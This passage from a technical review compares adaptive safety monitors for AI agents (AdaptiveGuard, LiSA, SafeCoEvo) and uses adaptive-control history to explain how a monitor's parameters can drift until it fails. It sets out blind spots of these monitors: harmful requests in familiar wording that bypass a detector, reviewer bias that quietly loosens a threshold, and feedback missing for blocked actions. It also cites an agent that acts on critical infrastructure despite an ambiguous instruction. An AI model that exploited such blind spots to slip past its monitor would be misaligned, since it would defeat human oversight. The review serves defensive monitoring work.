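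For the learning test, the developers set aside 50 prompts of each attack type and trained AdaptiveGuard on the remaining 50 or so, one at a time. It reached its best detection rate after a median of 2 updates, while Llama Guard, Meta's much larger guard, needed 4 with the same training method. After training, AdaptiveGuard had a median F1 score of 0.85 on the 954 ordinary prompts, compared with 0.80 for the larger of two Llama Guard models. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe prompts that the guard flags).

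All the prompts in these updates were unsafe, so the guard saw no examples of prompts it should allow. A guard that learned to block everything would score 100 percent on the attack tests. On the ordinary prompts, 640 of the 954 were unsafe, so its precision would be 0.67 and its recall 1, for an F1 of about 0.80. When the developers trained all of the guard's weights instead of only the added ones, the F1 on ordinary prompts was 0.80 for every attack. Full training may therefore have produced a guard that blocks nearly everything. Training only the added weights gave a better F1 of 0.85, which favors that method, but this is only about 0.05 higher than a guard that blocks everything would score.

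The main test also reset the guard to its starting point before each attack. Another test let a single guard learn all ten attacks in a row. That guard detected 100 percent of held-out prompts for each attack, but the paper reports no score on ordinary prompts for this test, which is the closest to real use.

Ming and colleagues later tested AdaptiveGuard on six threats from Sangfor's traffic. Three were new ways to disguise a request, and three were new kinds of harmful content in ordinary language. On two of the content threats, misinformation about territorial sovereignty and misinformation that could lead to physical harm, the detector never fired, so the guard learned nothing. AdaptiveGuard's F1 scores on these two were 0.19 and 0.70, while Sangfor's own guard scored 0.99 on both. AdaptiveGuard learns only from requests its detector flags, and the detector looks for strange wording,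 so harmful content in familiar wording never enters the training data.

### LiSA: rules around a frozen guard

*LiSA* keeps the guard's weights fixed and changes only the rules the guard reads. During the day, the guard allows or refuses each action, and users report some of its mistakes. At the end of the day, a stronger model uses the new reports to write at most three broad rules, such as one that lets people in confidential roles share public information. LiSA then groups all its rules by similarity and keeps one from each group word for word. Because no model rewrites the merged rules, they avoid the gradual decay that Zhang and colleagues describe.

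Broad rules fail where similar cases need different answers. For example, mentioning that a friend attended a public lecture may be fine, but not if the lecture was a meeting of a fringe group. LiSA looks for clusters of similar reports that have different answers, and adds narrow rules that list what distinguishes the cases.

LiSA gives the guard a broad rule only after enough reports support it. If s reports support the rule and c contradict it, LiSA models the rule's true accuracy with a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution and computes the value that the accuracy exceeds with 95 percent probability. The rule passes if this value is at least 0.55. With no contradictions, the value is 0.05^(1/(1+s)), so four supporting reports are just too few (0.549) and five are enough (0.607). With one contradiction, the rule needs seven supporting reports. If no broad rule passes and no narrow rule applies,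 the original guard decides alone.

The experiments simulated deployment with three benchmarks. Two concerned privacy, with 50 queries a day for 10 days, and one concerned harmful agent tasks, with 60 a day for 5 days. The system received corrections only for its mistakes and was tested on separate cases after each day. Each score below is the mean of the F1 scores for "allow" and "refuse" on the last day, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guard. In the last column, each reported correction had a 20 percent chance of being wrong.

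| Method | What it keeps | Correct reports | 20% wrong reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| AGrail | A safety checklist | 0.857 | 0.832 |
| Synapse | Individual cases | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| ReasoningBank | Broad rules | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | Broad and narrow rules, with the evidence test | 0.962 | 0.917 |

Broad rules scored higher than individual cases when the reports were correct, but slightly lower when many were wrong, because one bad report could become a rule that affected many later decisions. The evidence test mattered most when many reports were wrong, and removing it lowered LiSA's score from 0.917 to 0.854. When the reports were correct, the narrow rules mattered more, and removing them lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.931.

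The evidence test is weaker than its formula suggests, because the reports that produce a rule also count as its first evidence. LiSA credits a new rule with every report from the same day that has the same answer, whatever the report's subject. Suppose users report eight mistakes in a day, and the guard should have allowed the action in seven of them. Any new "allow" rule then starts with seven supporting reports and one contradiction, which is enough to pass at once, even if only two of the seven concern the rule's subject. If two rules from the same day later merge, LiSA adds their counts, so the same reports are counted twice. Requiring support from later days would be a simple remedy.

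LiSA's decisions also affect the evidence it receives later. When a rule prevents a mistake, there is no report of that mistake to count in the rule's favour. The paper acknowledges that its mathematical guarantee for individual rules doesn't account for this feedback.

### SafeCoEvo: fast rules and slow weights

*SafeCoEvo* combines the two approaches. After each task, a second model reads the full record of what the agent did, along with feedback on whether the outcome was safe and the task was complete. It may then edit the harness of instructions and rules around the agent, including guidance on how to interpret the guard's verdicts. It is instructed to make the narrowest useful edit, or none.

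In one example, a user asks the agent to deal with power outages in the northern part of a city. The system lists only Sectors 1, 2 and 3. The agent admits that it isn't clear which is the northern one, but acts on Sector 1 anyway. The resulting lesson is that future agents should resolve such an ambiguity, or ask the user, before changing critical infrastructure.

The guard, a separate model with 4 billion parameters, trains less often, on its stored verdicts and the feedback that followed. The reward R is +0.5 for passing a safe event and −0.5 for flagging one. The paper describes passing an unsafe event as carrying the largest penalty but prints the value as +1.0, so a minus sign is presumably missing. The printed list also omits the reward for correctly flagging an unsafe event. The penalty is larger for a missed danger because it is worse than a false alarm, but false alarms are still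 penalized so that the guard can't improve its score by flagging everything.

Training then minimises

L = −E[min(ρR, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)R)] + β · KL(π‖π_ref)

E is the average over the stored verdicts. The ratio ρ is the probability that the new guard gives the recorded verdict, divided by the probability under the guard that produced it. The clip function limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. For example, suppose ε = 0.2 and the old guard had a 50 percent chance of passing a safe event. Raising that chance to 60 percent increases the reward, but raising it further adds nothing. This limits how much one lucky or mislabelled verdict can change the guard.

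The clip limits change only within one round of training, so small changes could still add up over many rounds. The last term addresses this by penalizing differences from the initial guard. KL measures how far the new guard's verdict probabilities, π, differ from the initial guard's, π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty always compares the new guard with the initial one, it works somewhat like leakage in adaptive control. But it applies only to the guard's verdicts on the training events, and may not prevent its verdicts from changing on events it has not seen.

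The main experiment ran 1,024 tasks in a fixed order. An attacker tried to misdirect the agent in 620 of them, and the other 404 tested safety without such an attack. Every version used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to do the tasks. Two of the comparison systems were SafeHarness, which surrounds the agent with fixed safety instructions and controls, and SHE, which revises safety instructions after each task.

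| Version | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 74.71% | 22.66% |
| Agent with a fixed guard | 28.13% | 26.76% |
| SafeHarness | 40.38% | 43.65% |
| SHE | 24.06% | 63.93% |
| SafeCoEvo, static | 28.42% | 43.75% |
| SafeCoEvo, only the rules change | 17.97% | 75.20% |
| SafeCoEvo, full | 14.01% | 76.08% |

Changing the rules produced most of the improvement. The comparison slightly understates the benefit of retraining the guard, because retraining could help only in the second half, where it lowered the rate of unsafe outcomes by a further 7.81 percentage points.

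The gains came mainly from the tasks with attacks, where changing the rules raised completion from 28 percent to 79 percent and cut unsafe outcomes from 25 percent to 10 percent. On tasks without attacks, completion rose only from 67 percent to 69 percent, and unsafe outcomes fell from 33 percent to 30 percent. The rules instruct both the agent and the guard, so the results in the table reflect a better-informed agent as well as a better monitor, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

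On a separate test with attacks in new settings, the adapted system had no unsafe outcomes in 200 tasks, compared with 20 percent for the static version. But on 100 tasks without attacks, the adapted system had 23 percent unsafe outcomes and the static version had 17 percent, though a difference of six tasks could be chance. Retraining the guard on all 1,024 tasks lowered the adapted system's rate to 17 percent, the same as the static version's.

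Retraining the guard for too long also made it worse. Its performance on 200 validation tasks improved until the 13th pass through its training data and then declined, although the training loss stayed low. The developers avoided the decline because they had labelled tasks on which to compare versions, whereas an operator who looked only at the training loss would have continued training.

### Long operation remains untested

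None of these experiments includes an opponent that responds to the monitor's updates, so none shows whether a monitor and an agent that adapt to each other would remain stable over time.

AdaptiveGuard was tested on existing attack prompts, and its longest run without a reset used about 490 of them. A real attacker would change tactics as the guard improved. LiSA ran for at most ten days and 500 queries, also chosen in advance. Its guard's weights are frozen and can't drift, but its rules still could, and ten refreshes are too few to show whether they do. In Zhang and colleagues' longer test, the harm from repeated rewriting became clear only over hundreds of steps.

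SafeCoEvo comes closer to a full loop because its rules also shape the guard's training data. The agent can request a verdict from the guard before it acts, but it is instructed not to do so for actions it already knows are unauthorised. As the rules teach the agent to recognise more of these actions, the guard will receive fewer of them. This could make the guard worse at catching obvious violations, which it would need to catch if the agent stopped following the rules. The experiment was too short to show this effect, and the task model did not change.

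Sangfor's guard has the best record in real use, with six rounds on live traffic. Attackers were free to adapt during those rounds, but Ming and colleagues did not measure whether any attackers did. The guard restarted from the base model each time, so it never accumulated changes in its weights. Its record therefore supports restarting but provides no evidence about continuous training.

An operator choosing now would be safest starting with a frozen guard that has stored cases and a few rules, each linked to the reports behind it. The operator can update this monitor quickly after an incident, and people can read what it has learned. Training weights is worthwhile when rules keep missing variants of the same attack. The better-supported approaches are then to retrain from a saved base model on both harmful and harmless examples, or to train detachable weights on the same mixture. SafeCoEvo's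 continual adjustment of a guard in service may work as well, but so far the evidence for it comes from a single update during use.

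## Checking for slow parameter drift

None of the experiments on updating monitors ran long enough to reveal slow parameter drift, a steady movement of learned parameters away from useful values, driven by small, persistent errors. Control engineers worked out in the early 1980s how such drift arises. It is hard to notice because the system can perform well, and even improve slightly, until it fails.

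### Why a small error is enough

The stability-based update law for the autopilot was dθ/dt = −γ · e · φ, where θ is a gain, γ the adaptation gain, e the error and φ the signal that θ multiplies. At any moment, θ is therefore its starting value minus γ times the integral of e · φ. Old contributions to the integral never decay, so if e · φ has even a small nonzero average, θ keeps drifting for as long as the system runs.

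The gain can drift even when the error averages zero. Suppose vibration adds a ripple to a sensor reading, so that the error is 0.1 sin 8t and the signal is 1 + 0.1 sin 8t. The product of the two ripples, 0.01 sin² 8t, is never negative and averages 0.005, so with γ = 1 and t in seconds, the gain moves by 18 in an hour. The ripple doesn't cancel out the way a random error unrelated to the signal mostly would, because the controller computes both the error and the signal from the same sensor reading.

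### An example small enough to check

In one example, a controller should hold a plant's only variable, x, at zero. Without control, x grows exponentially. The controller applies a force of −kx, but this force passes through two lags of 0.1 seconds each before it acts on the plant. In 0.1 seconds, the output of such a lag closes about 63 percent of the gap to a steady input. The designer's model omits the lags, so they are unmodeled dynamics. A constant disturbance d also acts on the plant.

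Plant: dx/dt = x + v + d

Control action: v is −kx after the two lags

Update: dk/dt = x²

The update law is the same as before, with γ = 1. Since the target is zero, the error is x, and the signal that k multiplies is −x. The update to k is therefore x², which is never negative, so k never decreases.

Suppose first that k is fixed. Whether x settles then depends on the roots of

0.01s³ + 0.19s² + 0.8s + (k − 1) = 0

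By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, the standard stability test for a cubic, oscillations die out only if k is greater than 1 and 0.19 × 0.8 is greater than 0.01 × (k − 1). Any fixed k between 1 and 16.2 therefore keeps the plant stable. Above 16.2, the corrections are so strong and so late that x oscillates with growing amplitude.

Now let k adapt, starting at 2, with d = 0.5. Because k changes slowly, x stays close to the value at which the forces balance, d/(k − 1). The update law becomes dk/dt = d²/(k − 1)², and its solution is

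(k − 1)³ = 1 + 3d²t = 1 + 0.75t

| Time (seconds) | k | Error x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 0.118 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 0.055 |
| 2,000 | 12.4 | 0.044 |
| 4,000 | 15.4 | 0.035 |
| 4,700 | 16.2 | 0.033 |

The loop becomes unstable at about 4,700 seconds, or 78 minutes, when the error is smaller than it has ever been. An engineer who watched only x would think the controller was still improving, and the controller would pass an hour-long test. After the loop becomes unstable, an oscillation builds up, slowly at first. Its square feeds into k, which makes the loop even less stable.

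Halving d to 0.25 makes the loop take four times as long to fail, about 18,700 seconds (a little over five hours), because the drift depends on d². With d = 0.05, the loop would last more than five days. A smaller disturbance makes the failure harder to find in testing but doesn't prevent it.

The failure needs both the disturbance and the lags. Without the disturbance, x settles at zero and k stops moving. Without the lags, k rises forever, but more and more slowly, and the plant stays stable at every value it reaches. The stability proofs of 1980 assumed away both. (A small leakage term, which pulls k back toward a chosen value, could stop the climb well short of 16.2.)

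### The simulations of Rohrs and colleagues

In his doctoral thesis at MIT, Rohrs (1982), in *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested the controllers that engineers had recently proved stable. The best-known account is a later paper by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. The designer's model of the plant is dy/dt = −y + 2u, the same form as the autopilot example. The simulated plant has an extra part:

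y = [2/(s + 1)] · [229/(s² + 30s + 229)] · u

Here s stands for differentiation with respect to time. The second factor contributes two unmodeled poles, which are the natural rates at which this part of the plant responds. An engineer could easily leave this factor out of a model because it settles about 15 times faster than the first, has almost no effect on slow signals, and is damped well enough that it does not oscillate by itself.

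The controller has the same two gains as the autopilot example, θ₁ on the command and θ₂ on the measured output. θ₁ started at 1.14 and θ₂ at 0.65, where the loop is stable, and the adaptation gains were 1. In the runs below, a disturbance is a signal added to the plant's output, such as sensor noise.

| Command | Disturbance | Seconds plotted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | 20 | Unstable |
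| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | 20 | No instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | 72 | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | 560 | Gains drift, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | 1,120 | Gains drift, then unstable |

The fourth run is the most worrying for anyone supervising an adaptive system, because the output appeared to settle into a steady ripple while the feedback gain θ₂ kept changing until the loop failed.

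The update law explains why. If A is the size of the ripple, the measured output is about 2 + A sin 8t and the error is about A sin 8t. Their product averages A²/2, which pushes θ₂ steadily upward. The other gain, θ₁, rises with it, because the output averages 2 whenever θ₁ = θ₂ + 0.5. Both gains can therefore increase together by a large amount without changing the average output. But with the gains held fixed, this plant becomes unstable once θ₂ exceeds about 17, because of the two poles the designer left out.

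### Failure through phase and failure through gain

Rohrs and colleagues attribute the unstable runs to two mechanisms. One depends on phase, which is how far the plant's output lags behind its input. At 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second), this plant delays a sine wave by half a cycle, which turns it upside down, so a correction meant to cancel the ripple adds to it instead.

The update law makes this worse because, when the error and the signal contain the same sine wave, the adaptive part of the controller responds to that frequency with a strength that grows in proportion to elapsed time. Eventually, a ripple that travels once around the loop comes back larger than it started, and all the signals grow very quickly. The gains may still be at values that would be safe if held fixed. In the first run, they were well inside the stable range when the system failed.

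At 8 radians per second, the controlled plant lags by about 133 degrees rather than 180, so the ripple does not reinforce itself in this way. This fits the stable run, although that run lasted 20 seconds, which is too short to rule out slower instability.

Through the gain mechanism, any lasting disturbance, at any frequency or even constant, can push the parameters until the loop becomes unstable. This mechanism is usually much slower. With a disturbance of the same size, the plot of the 8 rad/s run covers 560 seconds, compared with 72 seconds for the run at 16.1 rad/s. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output, as in the scalar example. Ordinary feedback removes most of a slow disturbance, so the constant disturbance had to be as large as 3 to cause failure in a comparable time.

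How far the parameters can move before the loop fails also matters. In another run, the disturbance was only 0.1 sin 8t, but the unmodeled poles were less damped and somewhat slower. The parameters drifted more slowly, yet the system failed after about the same time because less drift was enough to make this plant unstable.

A designer can deal with the phase mechanism partly by keeping fast oscillations out of the commands. The gain mechanism is harder to avoid because nobody chooses the disturbances. Filtering the error doesn't solve the problem either, because according to Rohrs and colleagues, it only lowers the frequency at which a signal destabilises the loop.

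### How control engineers answered

The thesis concluded that none of the algorithms it considered, including the 1980 algorithm of Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines, could be used with confidence in practice, because instability would set in "with a high probability". The 1985 paper is more careful, limiting the warning to algorithms used exactly as published on plants with unmodeled dynamics. It also acknowledges that sufficiently varied input might overcome some of the problems.

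In a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Åström accepted the simulations but thought that the paper's explanation missed part of the problem. In his view, the trouble comes from estimating more parameters than the data can determine. As in the autopilot example, a constant command cannot determine both gains, so disturbances can move the pair along a curve until they reach values at which the unmodeled dynamics make the system unstable. A sine-wave command can determine two parameters, which stops the drift if the wave's frequency is low enough and its amplitude is large enough to outweigh the disturbances.

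Åström suggested that designers who cannot count on such a command check how informative the incoming data are, so that they "don't fit a model to bad data". When the data are not informative enough, the controller can add small test signals or stop adapting.

For the drift runs, Åström's account seems more useful. It explains why the output can look settled while the gains move, and it gives the designer something to do, which is to vary the input. But varied input can also be unsafe. The command at 16.1 radians per second varies enough to determine two parameters by the usual definition, and it made the loop unstable within 20 seconds. Rohrs and colleagues also make this point, and describe excitation as one side of a delicate trade-off.

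Two decades later, Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, treated the counterexample as one of several failures that the field had learned to explain and avoid. Anderson describes it as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. He also discusses the more general idea that a model identified from data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so a change that an adaptive algorithm recommends may cause instability. In Rohrs's plant, the simple model is accurate enough while θ₂ is near 0.65. By the time θ₂ approaches 17, the controller reacts so strongly that the neglected poles dominate, and the model that justified the update law no longer describes the plant.

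According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, some researchers responded by keeping the original update law and requiring the commands to be persistently exciting, while others changed the law itself. Neither approach restored the original guarantee for an arbitrary plant with arbitrary disturbances.

### What the X-15 accident does and does not show

Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the 1967 X-15 crash the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. However, it was not a case of slow parameter drift, and the adaptive system did not start it.

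Only one of the three X-15 aircraft had the adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that it raised its gains until the controls showed signs of oscillation and then lowered them, rather than using an update law based on error times signal. This kept the gains about as high as stability allowed. Pilots generally rated this aircraft as good as or better than the other two, especially on re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest.

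In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight of 15 November 1967 from NASA's records. One minute after launch, a motor in an experiment on the wingtip began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on for the flight computer and the instruments. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, continued the planned manoeuvres, and the aircraft slowly yawed to the right. It entered a spin shortly after the top of the climb.

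The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns and entered an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

Barshi and colleagues attribute the structural failure to the loads from this oscillation. The MH-96 was known to oscillate near its maximum gain, and they think the oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched the system off when he took manual control. They trace the events that led to the spin to the arcing equipment, which managers had not required anyone to test for flight conditions, and to the fact that neither the aircraft's systems nor ground control warned the pilot. They do not blame the MH-96 for those events. They think ground control could very likely have saved the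 flight by aborting it early. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* similarly describes the control system as having "contributed to" an accident that began with an electrical fault.

There are other explanations. According to the biographical page *Michael J. Adams*, the original accident board pointed to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experiments. Åström blames a gain that rose too slowly and refers to the account in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010).

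Their 2008 conference paper on the same accident, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the aircraft with the MH-96 and assumed that the electrical fault reduced one control surface's effectiveness by 80 percent. The simulation reproduced the slow change of heading, the spin and the limit cycle, but not the excessive wing-rocking before the peak or the recovery from the spin. A modern adaptive controller completed the simulated flight with the same fault. Dydek and colleagues conclude that this controller would have made every X-15 flight safe, but one assumed fault is weak evidence for that. The simulation does show that such a fault was enough to make the MH-96 lose control of the aircraft, whether or not that fault caused the accident.

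Ground control's response may be the most relevant part of the accident for someone supervising a monitor. The telemetry had been erratic from the first minute, and Adams had reported the warning lights and the loss of two of his stabilising systems. One minute before he reported the spin, ground control told him that his heading was "real good". The flight path still looked acceptable, and the controllers gave it more weight than the evidence of faults inside the aircraft.

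### Reviewer bias as the disturbance

A monitor's measured error depends on reviewers' labels. Random mistakes in those labels mostly cancel out over many cases, but a consistent bias in one direction does not, and it can affect the monitor the way the disturbance affects the plant.

Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 actions a week, all of them correctly. The reviewers judge each case against the rest of the queue, so they always clear the mildest 5 percent as false alarms. Every weekend, the operator raises the monitor's threshold just enough to stop flagging such cases. The next week's queue has 950 cases, and the reviewers again clear the mildest 5 percent. After a year of unchanged traffic, the monitor flags only about 69 actions a week (1,000 × 0.95⁵²). The reviewers still clear 5 percent of its flags every week, so an operator who measures no other error rate would miss the drift.

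Some biases cause only limited drift. If reviewers wrongly believe that deleting backups is harmless, the monitor learns to pass these deletions and stops changing once its decisions match theirs. The resulting blind spot is permanent and may be dangerous, but it does not keep growing. For the drift to continue, the bias has to survive every correction. This can happen when the reviewers' standard depends on what the monitor shows them, as in the example.

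Halving the reviewers' bias roughly doubles the time the monitor takes to drift by a given amount, rather than quadrupling it as the square law from the control examples would predict. If the reviewers wrongly clear 2.5 percent instead of 5, the monitor takes about 105 weeks to fall to 69 flags. The effect is squared in the control loop because the disturbance enters both the error and the signal, whereas here it enters only the error.

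Drift toward strictness can end more abruptly. For example, reviewers might hardly ever clear a flag because they would get into trouble for clearing a harmful action but not for confirming a flag on a harmless one. The monitor would then become stricter. If its flags rose by 3 percent a week from a starting point of 500 a week, a team that can review 1,000 a week would keep up for 23 weeks. In the 24th, flags would exceed the team's capacity and labels would begin to arrive late. Like the lags in the scalar example, the team's limited capacity does no harm until the parameter has drifted far enough.

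These cases are hypothetical, and the experiments on AdaptiveGuard, LiSA and SafeCoEvo did not test for them. The wrong reports in LiSA's tests were random, and random errors tend to cancel out.

### Signs to watch

The most important sign of drift is a parameter that keeps moving while the measured error stays flat. In the scalar example, k rose from 12.4 to 16.2 between 2,000 and 4,700 seconds, while the error fell by only 0.011. Parameters also move when a monitor is learning something useful, but then the error should fall noticeably. If the agent has changed, the error should rise first, then fall as the monitor adapts.

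An operator can check a parameter for slow drift by dividing its net movement over a period by the total length of its steps. If 100 steps of equal size go up or down at random, the ratio is typically about 0.08. If they all go the same way, it is 1. For a monitor with too many weights to follow one by one, the operator can measure the distance between the current weights and the starting ones. Between the 100th update and the 400th, this distance roughly doubles if the steps are random and quadruples if the weights drift steadily in one direction. In a monitor that learns written rules, the operator can track the number of rules that allow actions and the conditions attached to each.

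Several other signs can show up before the measured error does:

- The average update is not close to zero. The average error may be zero all the same, as with the ripple, so the operator has to log the updates themselves. Sorting them by reviewer and type of action can help locate the cause.
- The number of flags rises or falls for months although the traffic has not changed. This would have exposed the threshold example within weeks.
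- Two parameters move together so that their effects cancel on ordinary cases, like θ₁ and θ₂ in Rohrs's plant. Scores on common actions stay the same, but scores on unusual ones change.
- Reviewers' corrections lean one way. This means little if reviewers see only flagged cases, because clearing a flag is then the only correction they can make. A better check is to have a second reviewer label a random sample of passed and flagged actions without seeing the verdicts.
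- The monitor becomes touchy. Small changes in wording flip its verdicts, or each update reverses part of the one before. An adaptive loop near its limit oscillates in a similar way, so this sign may come too late to be much use alone.

None of these signs shows how close the parameters are to the limit. In the scalar example, the limit of 16.2 can be calculated from the equations, but a real monitor has no such equations. The operator can estimate its limit by moving the parameters of a copy further in the direction of the drift and testing the copy after each step on recorded cases with trusted labels, until its detection rate drops sharply. The real limit may be closer than this test suggests, because the agent in a recording cannot react to the changed monitor.

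## Keeping the training data informative

In reply to the simulations by Rohrs and colleagues, Åström argued that parameters drift when the data cannot determine all of them. Data that can determine all the parameters meet a condition called persistent excitation, which has an exact definition. A safety monitor's data often don't meet this condition, because harmful cases are rare and the monitor's own decisions prevent many of them from being labeled.

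### Persistent excitation

In the standard definition, which Annaswamy and Fradkov give, the regressor φ (the signals that the parameters multiply) is persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a positive number α such that, at every time t,

∫ φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ αI, with τ running from t to t + T

I is the identity matrix. The inequality means that for any unit vector w in parameter space, the integral of (φᵀw)² over the window is at least α. Since φᵀw is how much the prediction changes when the parameters move one unit along w, every possible change in the parameters must noticeably affect the predictions. This must hold in every window for as long as the system runs. At a single instant, φφᵀ carries information about only one direction, so the signals must vary within the window to cover the others.

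Hovd and Bitmead, in *Directional Leakage and Parameter Drift*, simulate a small plant that fails the condition:

yₖ₊₁ = −a·yₖ + b·uₖ

The true values of a and b are both 0.7, and the input u stays at 1. The output settles at b/(1 + a), or about 0.41. From then on, every measurement gives the same equation, b = 0.41 × (1 + a). The true pair satisfies it, but so do a = 0 with b = 0.41 and a = 1.4 with b = 0.99. The regressor (u, −y) stays at (1, −0.41), so raising b by 0.41 for every unit increase in a leaves all predictions unchanged. In the simulation, the estimates quickly reached the line defined by this equation, and measurement noise then moved them along it.

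A richer input helps only if it varies enough to determine all the unknown parameters. Hovd and Bitmead also simulated a controller with five unknown parameters and a command made of two sine waves, which can determine only four. The parameter estimates drifted over two million samples, yet the controller followed the command about as well as a version in which Hovd and Bitmead had stopped the drift.

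### How a burst happens

Drift of this kind can end in a burst, a sudden spell of large errors after a long calm. Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) found bursts in several widely used algorithms. Annaswamy and Fradkov retell an example from it, in which a controller tries to hold a plant's output at 1:

Plant: yₖ₊₁ = a·yₖ + b·uₖ

Controller: uₖ = −θ₁·yₖ + θ₂

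Together: yₖ₊₁ = g·yₖ + b·θ₂, where g = a − b·θ₁

Each step multiplies a small deviation from the target by the factor g, so the deviation shrinks toward zero if g is between −1 and 1.

If a = 0.5 and b = 1, the correct gains are θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = 1, but the output can rest at 1 whenever θ₂ = θ₁ + 0.5. During calm operation, the output is 1 and the input is 0.5 at every step, so the data confirm only this relation. Small disturbances can therefore push both gains upward together without any visible effect on the output.

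| θ₁ | θ₂ | g | A deviation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | Disappears in one step |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | −0.7 | Shrinks by 30 percent per step |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 | Changes sign forever |
| 1.6 | 2.1 | −1.1 | Exceeds 1 after 49 steps |

Once g passes −1, the output swings above and below the target, further each time. This burst also supplies the missing information. The controller learns by fitting uₖ = −θ₁·yₖ + θ₂·yₖ₊₁ to what it observes. Suppose that, with the gains in the last row, the output jumps from 0 to 2.1 after an input of 2.1. The equation becomes 2.1 = 2.1·θ₂, so θ₂ = 1, and the old relation then gives θ₁ = 0.5. In practice, the update rule moves the gains only part of the way to these values at each step and can stop at any pair that keeps the loop stable. The output settles, the data become uninformative again, and the drift resumes.

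Anderson's remedy was to use inputs that contain many frequencies. Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches*, also list avoiding bursts as a benefit of learning the true parameters. But varied data cannot repair a model that has the wrong form. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, describes a loop with a single adjustable parameter that even a constant output can determine. The plant adds a constant that the designer's model leaves out. As a result, the loop has a resting point where the output is exactly on target but the parameter is wrong. With Åström's settings and a target of 1, this resting point is stable when the constant is 0.9 but unstable when it is above about 0.95, and the loop can then burst repeatedly.

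### How much excitation is enough

The definition accepts any positive α, however small, but a very weak signal does not protect a system from disturbances. Narendra and Annaswamy found in 1986 how strong the signal has to be. For a plant whose internal state the controller can measure, all signals stay bounded if

ε₀ > k₀ · v_max

Here v_max is the largest disturbance, and ε₀ is the level of excitation, measured in the direction where the reference model's signals vary least. The constant k₀ depends on how quickly the reference model settles. For a plant with one variable, such as the autopilot, k₀ is 1/aₘ, so k₀·v_max is the largest error that the disturbance could sustain if the gains were already right. With aₘ = 2 and disturbances of up to 0.4, the excitation has to exceed 0.2. Annaswamy and Fradkov also report a partial converse, that for some systems and disturbances, some signals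 make a gain drift to infinity.

*Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) gives a construction that shows why the size of the signal has to be compared with the size of the disturbance. Suppose an output equals a signal times an unknown parameter, plus a disturbance. The true parameter is 1, the signal is 0.01 and the disturbance is 0.04. The output is then 0.05, exactly as if the parameter were 5 and there were no disturbance, so a good estimator will settle on 5. If the signal later jumps to 10, the estimator will predict 50, but the output will be about 10.

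This burst stays the same size if the disturbance and the signal before the burst are both halved. Tsakalis proved that, for a wide class of algorithms, arbitrarily small disturbances can cause bursts. The maximum size of these bursts depends on how strong the signal can become and how wrong the parameters can be. He also showed that the true parameters can change during a quiet period without affecting the measured error, so the estimator cannot detect the change until the signal returns.

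A monitor in a quiet period is in a similar position. If a reviewer wrongly clears three cases of agents copying customer data, the mistakes hardly matter among 500 correctly labelled cases of the same kind. If there are only five such cases in total, the three wrong labels outnumber the two right ones. The monitor's measured error stays low because such cases are rare, and the full effect appears only when an attacker starts copying data on a large scale. In the meantime, the agent may also have acquired new ways of doing harm that nobody has labelled.

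### When labels depend on the decision

Even when harmful cases are common, a monitor gets no labels from actions that are blocked or never reviewed, a problem known in machine learning as censored feedback. *Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback* (2024) studies a decision-maker who learns true labels only for people whose scores reach a threshold, just as a lender learns only whether the applicants it approves repay. New data therefore accumulate above the threshold, while the sample below it does not change.

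Missing labels provably make online learning harder. *Learning Thresholds with Latent Values and Censored Feedback* (2023) shows that for one threshold-learning problem of this kind, the best achievable regret over T rounds grows like T^(2/3) if either the rewards or the distribution of cases changes smoothly. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 464 after 10,000 rounds, compared with 100 in ordinary online learning, where regret grows like √T. Without any smoothness, no algorithm can reliably find a nearly optimal threshold.

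Mistakes can also persist because nobody observes them. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) describes a learner that combines many simple predictors and receives a label only when it commits to a prediction. The learner discards a predictor after a fixed number of observed mistakes, so a predictor that errs only when labels are missing stays in use.

Tools that help reviewers may worsen the imbalance if operators also train monitors on the results. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) ranks an agent monitor's alarms so that people can review the likely false ones first. It sensibly leaves the monitor's original decisions in place. But if an operator trained the monitor on these reviews, most of the new labels would push it toward flagging less.

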